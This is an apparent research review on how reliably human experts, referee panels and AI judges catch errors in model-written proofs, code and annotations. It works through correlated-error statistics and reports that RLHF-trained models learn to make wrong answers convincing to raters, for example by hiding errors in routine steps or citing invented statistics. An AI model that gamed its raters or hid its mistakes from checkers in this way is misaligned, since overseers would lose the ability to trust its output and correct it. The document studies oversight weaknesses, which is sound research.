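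Barkallah and colleagues used the 24 errors to test a checker that rewrites a proof as short, self-contained blocks and has GPT-5.5 examine each one separately. One run found 66% of the errors the referees had found, and repeated runs raised this to 71%. When asked to find errors in the whole proof at once, the model found 54%. The specialists caught many errors that a strong model missed, even with web search.

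In a single run, about 23% of the checker's objections, or roughly five, matched nothing on the referees' list. Barkallah and colleagues counted these as false alarms because they treated the list as complete. But some may be real errors that the referees missed. Most of the apparent false alarms checked in *Eval-Pair Matrix* turned out to be real errors. A mathematician could check these few objections by hand.

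### When automated graders catch what people overlooked

The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath exposed faults that expert vetting had missed, although people had written those problems.

Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 mathematics papers, posted between 2023 and 2025, whose authors later corrected 109 errors. The authors presumably believed their proofs when they posted them. Eight runs of the block-by-block checker, this time with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, found roughly 60% of the errors. The checker also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, which an author would have had to sort through. The model may have seen some of the corrected versions during training, which would have made those errors easier to find.

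Evidence about graders of AI outputs is thinner. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared an automated grader with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models to Olympiad-style problems. The grader had a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. They think the grader could identify nuances that human graders might overlook, which is a more cautious claim than a count of confirmed human mistakes.

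The reported failures are the automated grader's. It accepted a solution containing the argument that if A is at least as large as both B and C, then B must be at least as large as C. It tended to score solutions too high, but it also rejected some unusual ones that were largely correct. In one of these, the central lemma was false as written because it left out a condition. The human grader saw that adding the condition would repair the proof and gave it six points out of seven.

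### How well expertise protects

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison between human experts and AI judges on written proofs. Five models attempted 272 university-level problems, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Each of the 48 graders had at least taken PhD-level courses and graded only problems in fields where they had published. Two experts graded each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The graders spent over 1,000 hours in total, or about 45 minutes of combined time per proof.

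The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven AI judges also graded them, and the most lenient, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers considered the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed. Two of the judges also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. If the experts were right, they rejected many flawed proofs that looked rigorous enough for an AI judge to pass.

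But Gonzalez and colleagues treat the experts' grades as correct, so their figures can't be used to identify proofs that fooled the experts. When an expert passes a bad proof and an AI judge fails it, the judge appears too harsh. DeepSeek-V3 failed about 110, or 12.3%, of the proofs that the experts had passed. Many of these were probably sound, since the researchers found that the model penalised valid proofs that departed from standard templates. Still, those 110 would be a sensible place to look for the experts' mistakes.

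Outside mathematics, OpenAI's contractors missed many of the bugs that other contractors had planted in code, and wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Researchers arranged the errors in both studies, so the results show that experts can miss mistakes, but not whether they miss more after a model has learned to persuade ordinary raters.

### Does training against raters also fool experts?

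Wen and colleagues found that raters approved far more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF, but they had no experts judge the same answers. Whether experts would be fooled too depends on what made the wrong answers convincing to the raters. The table uses invented figures for three ways of presenting a wrong answer.

| Presentation of the wrong answer | Raters approve | Experts approve |
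|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 5% |
| Passes the raters' usual checks | 70% | 5% |
| Confident prose with plausible citations | 70% | 25% |

Training on raters' approval equally rewards wrong answers that mislead mainly raters and wrong answers that also mislead experts. Suppose a model begins with plain wrong answers, which raters approve 20% of the time and experts 5% of the time, and ends up giving only one of these two kinds. Raters' false approval rate rises to 70% in either case, but the experts' rate stays at 5% with the first kind and rises to 25% with the second. Data from raters alone can't distinguish the two outcomes.

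Some of what Wen's models learned seems to fit the second row. A developer with thorough tests should catch a program that works only on simple inputs, and an argument with invented statistics fails once somebody looks them up.

In First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI proofs often treated the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest step, sometimes with only an appeal to "standard arguments". A non-specialist may take the detail for rigour, but a specialist knows which step is hard and reads it first.

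That knowledge helps much less when an error is buried in a long calculation. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, and a specialist checks the five hardest and a random third of the other 35. They will catch a flaw in a hard step if they recognise it, but they will skip a flawed routine step two times out of three. A model that learned to put its mistakes in routine steps would fool specialists too, because they don't have the patience to check every step.

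Experts also tend to fill in gaps that other readers would stumble over. One of the First Proof solutions to problem 7 used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees took it to mean a condition from the problem statement and passed the proof on that reading. In the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, several AI judges graded proofs in complex analysis more harshly than the experts did. The researchers attributed this to experts accepting steps that everyone in the field knows. This is usually the right way to read a proof, but it means that an expert may supply an argument the model never had, or assume that one exists when it doesn't.

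Training on experts' approval instead of raters' wouldn't remove the problem, because it would reward errors that experts miss. The same applies to automatic checkers, which Barkallah and colleagues suggest using as a reward signal. Their checker missed about a third of the errors that referees found, so a model trained on its verdicts could learn to make the kinds of errors it misses. Mathematicians would probably still catch many of these, since the referees did, but they might not catch the errors a model makes after more training.

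Freitag and colleagues compared experts and non-experts directly by showing the same machine translations to professional translators and crowd workers. Their results suggest that experts are less easily fooled by fluent text. But the translation systems dated from 2020, before RLHF became routine, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a model has been trained on crowd workers' approval.

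The programming half of Wen's experiment would be the easiest to extend. Experienced developers and students like the original raters would judge programs the model wrote before and after RLHF, and unit tests would supply the labels. If the developers' false approval rate rose about as much as the students', the effect would have carried over to experts. If it stayed flat, a panel of such developers would be a sound check on the students, at least for that model.

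Such a study would have to be much larger than the original. Suppose developers approve 10% of the wrong programs a model writes before RLHF and 15% of those it writes after. With 100 wrong programs of each kind, the difference has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so a real rise of five points could easily be mistaken for chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need roughly 700 wrong programs of each kind, plus some correct ones so that the developers couldn't just reject everything.

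## How can a panel agree and still be wrong?

If a persuasive output fools every expert on a panel, their agreement makes the wrong label look right. Kappa and similar measures only show how consistent the experts are. Consistent experts are also accurate if they make their mistakes independently, because two experts will then rarely make the same one. But experts who trained in the same field, read the same text and skip the same steps probably share many of their mistakes.

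### A blind spot with a kappa of 0.90

Suppose three experts grade the 1,000 outputs from the earlier example, of which 300 are wrong. Sixty of the wrong outputs contain a flaw that none of the experts can see, so all three pass them. On each of the other 940 outputs, each expert is right 98% of the time, and their grading mistakes are independent.

Any two of these experts agree on all 60 flawed outputs and on 96.1% of the rest (0.98² + 0.02²), or 96.3% overall. Each of them calls about 249 outputs wrong, so chance agreement is 0.249² + 0.751², or 62.6%. Kappa is (0.963 − 0.626)/(1 − 0.626), or 0.90. Most researchers would be very happy with that kappa, but the panel misses a fifth of the wrong outputs.

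If the same experts had no blind spot and were right 98% of the time on all 1,000 outputs, kappa would be 0.91, so nobody could tell the two panels apart by their agreement. Dawid and Skene's method would also give the wrong answer for the panel with the blind spot. It would estimate that about 24% of the outputs are wrong and that the experts catch 98% of them.

Adding experts of the same kind doesn't catch the errors they all miss. One expert misses about 65 of the 300 wrong outputs, 60 because no expert of that kind can see the error and about five through carelessness. A majority vote of three or nine such experts removes nearly all the careless mistakes but still misses the 60.

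### What shared mistakes do to the false approval rate

A re-grading study underestimates the raters' false approval rate most when the experts miss the same errors as the raters. Suppose raters approved 120 of 300 wrong outputs, a false approval rate of 40%. If the experts miss half of those 120 errors but catch all 180 that the raters rejected, the study finds 60 false approvals among 240 wrong outputs, a rate of 25%.

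If experts never condemn a right output, the measured rate is:

measured false approval rate = F(1 − s) / [F(1 − s) + (1 − F)(1 − t)]

If experts miss the same share of the errors that raters approved as of the errors that raters rejected, the measured rate at which raters approve errors is still correct. When the errors that fool raters also fool experts, the experts miss a larger share of the approved errors, and the raters look better than they are.

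Now suppose RLHF makes 60 more of the wrong outputs convincing, so raters approve 180 of the 300. The table shows two ways the experts might respond.

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF, experts still miss half | After RLHF, experts miss more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that raters approve | 120 | 180 | 180 |
| Of those, missed by the experts | 60 | 90 | 140 |
| True false approval rate | 40% | 60% | 60% |
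| Measured false approval rate | 25% | 43% | 25% |
| Share of all outputs that experts call wrong | 24% | 21% | 16% |

If the experts still miss half of the errors that raters approve, the study detects most of the rise in the false approval rate. If they miss 140 of the 180, it detects none of it. The developer would see raters' approval go up from 75% to 81%, the panel's count of wrong outputs fall by a third, and the false approval rate stay at 25%. The model would look better, even though it makes as many mistakes as before and raters approve more of them.

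Independent expert errors push the result the other way, as in the earlier example where they turned a true 40% into a measured 45.7%. This also happens in medicine. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy of campylobacter diagnostic tests* looked at five tests for a gut infection in 623 patient samples. One of the five, growing the bacteria in a laboratory, is the usual reference standard but misses some infections. When it served as the reference, the other four tests' correct positive results for those missed infections counted as false alarms, which made the four tests look worse than they were.

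When experts both miss errors and condemn right outputs, the direction of the bias depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose raters approve 40% of wrong outputs. Experts miss half of these errors but catch all the errors that raters reject. They also condemn 5% of right outputs, and raters approve 90% of those. If 300 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the measured false approval rate is 33%. If 50 are wrong, it is 60%. At about 170, the two biases cancel and the measured rate happens to match the true 40%.

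Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern for medical tests in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test accuracy*. They considered a test and a reference standard that are each right 80% of the time and tend to make the same mistakes. The test seems to catch fewer cases than it really does when the disease is rare, and more when it is common. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated imperfect reference labels and found that even a classifier no better than chance could score fairly high on one popular measure.

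These biases often nearly cancel in a comparison. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference standard had little effect on the measured difference between two tests, unless one test shared many of its errors with the reference and the other shared none. A comparison of raters before and after RLHF could come close to that exception if both raters and experts accept the trained model's wrong answers, while mainly raters accepted the earlier ones.

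### How many independent opinions a panel holds

Statisticians can account for shared mistakes by calculating an effective number of experts, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of experts and ρ is the average correlation between their mistakes. ρ is 0 if the experts err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the example with the blind spot, ρ is about 0.75, so three experts are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. Adding more experts with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 1.3. Researchers can calculate ρ only for outputs whose correct labels they already know, whereas kappa requires only the verdicts.

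Most measurements of this kind come from panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The reference label for each of 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority vote of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, with a ceiling of about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than the rest, since the panel was wrong 37% of the time when any model disagreed.

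Kohli estimates that ten human annotators on this task are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. That is higher than the estimate for the models, but the calculation draws the ten labels from the same 100 people whose majority vote is treated as the right answer. If most of those people make the same mistake, it becomes the reference label, and the calculation doesn't count it as an error. So the human figure is probably too high, and it doesn't rule out mistakes that most annotators share.

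More accurate judges may share more of their remaining mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five small open models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4. Adjusting for item difficulty barely changed the correlation between judges' errors, although the researchers measured difficulty by how the weaker models did. They don't claim to know the cause, and nobody seems to have run the same test on human specialists.

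### Multiplying error rates

Some annotation schemes explicitly depend on independence. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) describes a scheme for accurately transcribing French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906. Two AI models from different companies transcribe each field, such as a doctor's name or address. The scheme accepts their answer if they agree, and a person decides if they differ. A second pair of models and a second person do the same, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

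The models in the first pair had error rates of 8.7% and 4.4%. Yi multiplies these to get 0.38% and concludes that fewer than one accepted field in 250 should be wrong. The second pair's error rates were 6.9% and 14.1%, which multiply to 0.97%. Multiplying the two products gives a chance of under 0.004% that a wrong field survives both systems. At that rate, the expected number of errors on the test page of 380 fields is 0.014, but two errors remained.

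The prediction is a slightly unfair test of the scheme, because Yi's rates count wrong words and a field can contain several. But if the pairs' errors had been independent, their disagreement on 18.4% and 26.3% of the fields would imply at most about 0.1 surviving errors.

Both errors came from unclear print. In one surname, an accent looked like a speck of dirt. Three models left the accent out, the fourth skipped the entry, and the final reviewer didn't notice. In another name, three of the four models read a hyphen as a faded letter, and the person who settled the disagreement chose the majority's reading. The multiplication assumes that people resolve every disagreement correctly, so it leaves out this second kind of failure. The final reviewer had also settled the second pair's disagreements, so the two layers could also share that person's mistakes.

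If the errors of two annotators have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

For the first pair, ρ = 0 gives Yi's 0.38%. A ρ of 0.2, about the average that Hossain and colleagues found among their ten open-model judges, gives 1.5%, four times as high. With no assumption about ρ, the only safe upper bound is the smaller of the two error rates, 4.4%.

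Yi also had a person check 60 randomly chosen fields that the models had agreed on, and the person found no errors. By the rule of three, up to about 5% of such fields could still be wrong. Confirming an error rate below 0.4% would take about 750 fields without an error. Even then, the person checking would be reading the same faint print as the models and could make the same mistakes.

A panel of experts can agree and still be wrong when its members miss the same errors. If three experts each miss 10% of errors, and they all miss the same ones, the panel misses 100 errors in 1,000. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only one in 1,000.

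### Models that agree with each other but not with people

In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) asked people and models to judge whether later astronomy papers had answered each of 90 research questions, using four labels from "answered" to "not addressed". Two human annotators, a professional team and a non-expert, worked independently and had a kappa of only 0.17. Two recent models from different companies, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions, for a kappa of 0.60. But each model's kappa with the professional team was only 0.21.

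Checking one model against the other would have made the labels look fairly reliable. The models weren't necessarily wrong, but the human annotators agreed at 0.17, so their labels can't serve as a reference for judging the models. Mao blames the four categories, which didn't specify how much progress counts as an answer. The study also provides little evidence about how well specialists would agree, because it had only two human annotators, one of them a non-expert.

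High agreement can also come from a shared habit. Two older models in the study, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71 because both almost never used the label "answered". Experts who all give well-written answers the benefit of the doubt could agree for a similar reason.

### Checks that break the pattern

Researchers should direct any different kind of check at the outputs that the whole panel approved, because those include the errors that every expert missed. In the example with the kappa of 0.90, all three experts approve about 719 outputs, and 60 of these (8%) are wrong. If a check can detect the flaw, applying it to 40 of the 719 at random gives a 97% chance of finding at least one wrong output, but finding such a check is the hard part.

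A panel may catch more mistakes if its experts have different training. A chemist, for example, may notice something that three doctors miss. But experts from different employers or universities may still make similar mistakes. In Kohli's study, the two models in each of the three pairs with the most similar mistakes came from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a larger benefit from mixing model families, with an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, but its 21 judges were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

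Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five weaker models to six leading ones. The mixed group's majority vote was right on 91.5% of items, but three of the leading models alone were right on 93.3%. A majority vote wastes much of the benefit of a different viewpoint. If a fourth expert who can see half of the hidden flaws joins the panel in the example, the other three outvote that expert every time. The fourth expert's objections help only if each one prompts a closer look at the item.

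A panel can agree and still be wrong when the evidence it reviews doesn't show the flaw. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference label was a human reading of the same image the software had analysed. In one study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray showed 27% of the cases that tissue samples confirmed, while a 3D scan showed 89%. Two dentists can therefore look at the same X-ray and agree that a diseased tooth is healthy.

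One family of AI products found 92.3% of cases in a study where people reading the same X-rays had set the labels, and 47.9% in a study where two specialists had set them from 3D scans. The studies also differed in size and patients, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Hiding the software's output from the dentists reading the X-rays wouldn't close the gap, because the X-ray doesn't show the disease.

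A panel that grades text can give its experts evidence the raters may not have had, such as the cited papers, the patient's records or the data behind a chart. This evidence can also have gaps, as the 3D scans do.

Running a program gives the same result however convincing its comments are. Wen and colleagues report that after RLHF, the model's programs made fewer of the common errors that people usually check for. Experienced developers who check for the same errors may also miss the remaining faults, while a test on an input that triggers one will still fail. However, people choose the inputs, so the tests miss cases those people don't think of. Tests also check only behaviour, and maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed.

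Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then checks every step. That would catch a flaw in a tedious calculation, where First Proof's referees might lose patience. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person still has to check that the statement, and every definition in it, means what the mathematicians intended. A panel could agree on that and be wrong, though it has far less to read. Few outputs outside mathematics and software can be put in this form.

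**Later outcomes.** Events can settle some questions without any expert, such as whether a bridge design held or a forecast came true. Mao's study tries this with research questions. A system must write the questions using only papers published before a chosen date, and in principle one can then check whether later papers answered them.

Someone has to read those papers and decide, and the two annotators who did so reached an agreement of 0.17. Scientists may also ignore a good question because the telescope it needs doesn't exist yet. Outcomes are also slow to arrive. Mao froze 200 new questions in August 2026 to score against papers published from 2027 to 2030. Outcomes exist only for outputs that somebody acted on, and a patient may recover despite bad advice.

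Planted errors can also show how much the whole panel misses, but researchers can't plant a flaw they wouldn't think of. Mechanical changes, such as altering a number in a calculation, help a little. Mao did something similar by giving a model judge the papers retrieved for a different question. The judge still marked the original question as taken up in 20% of cases, against 74% with the right papers, so some of its positive verdicts didn't depend on which papers it was given.

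Correcting a false approval rate requires s and t separately, so the raters must grade the planted errors too. Suppose researchers plant 50 errors and raters approve 20 of them. The experts miss 10 of those 20 and none of the other 30, so s = 50% and t = 0. In the main study, the experts found 60 errors among the approved outputs and 180 among the rejected ones. Dividing the 60 by 1 − s gives 120, so the corrected rate is 120/(120 + 180), or 40%.

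With only 20 approved seeds, the 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 27% to 73%, so the corrected rate could be between 31% and 55%. The corrected rate will also be too low if the model has learned through RLHF to hide its errors better than the researchers hid the seeded ones.
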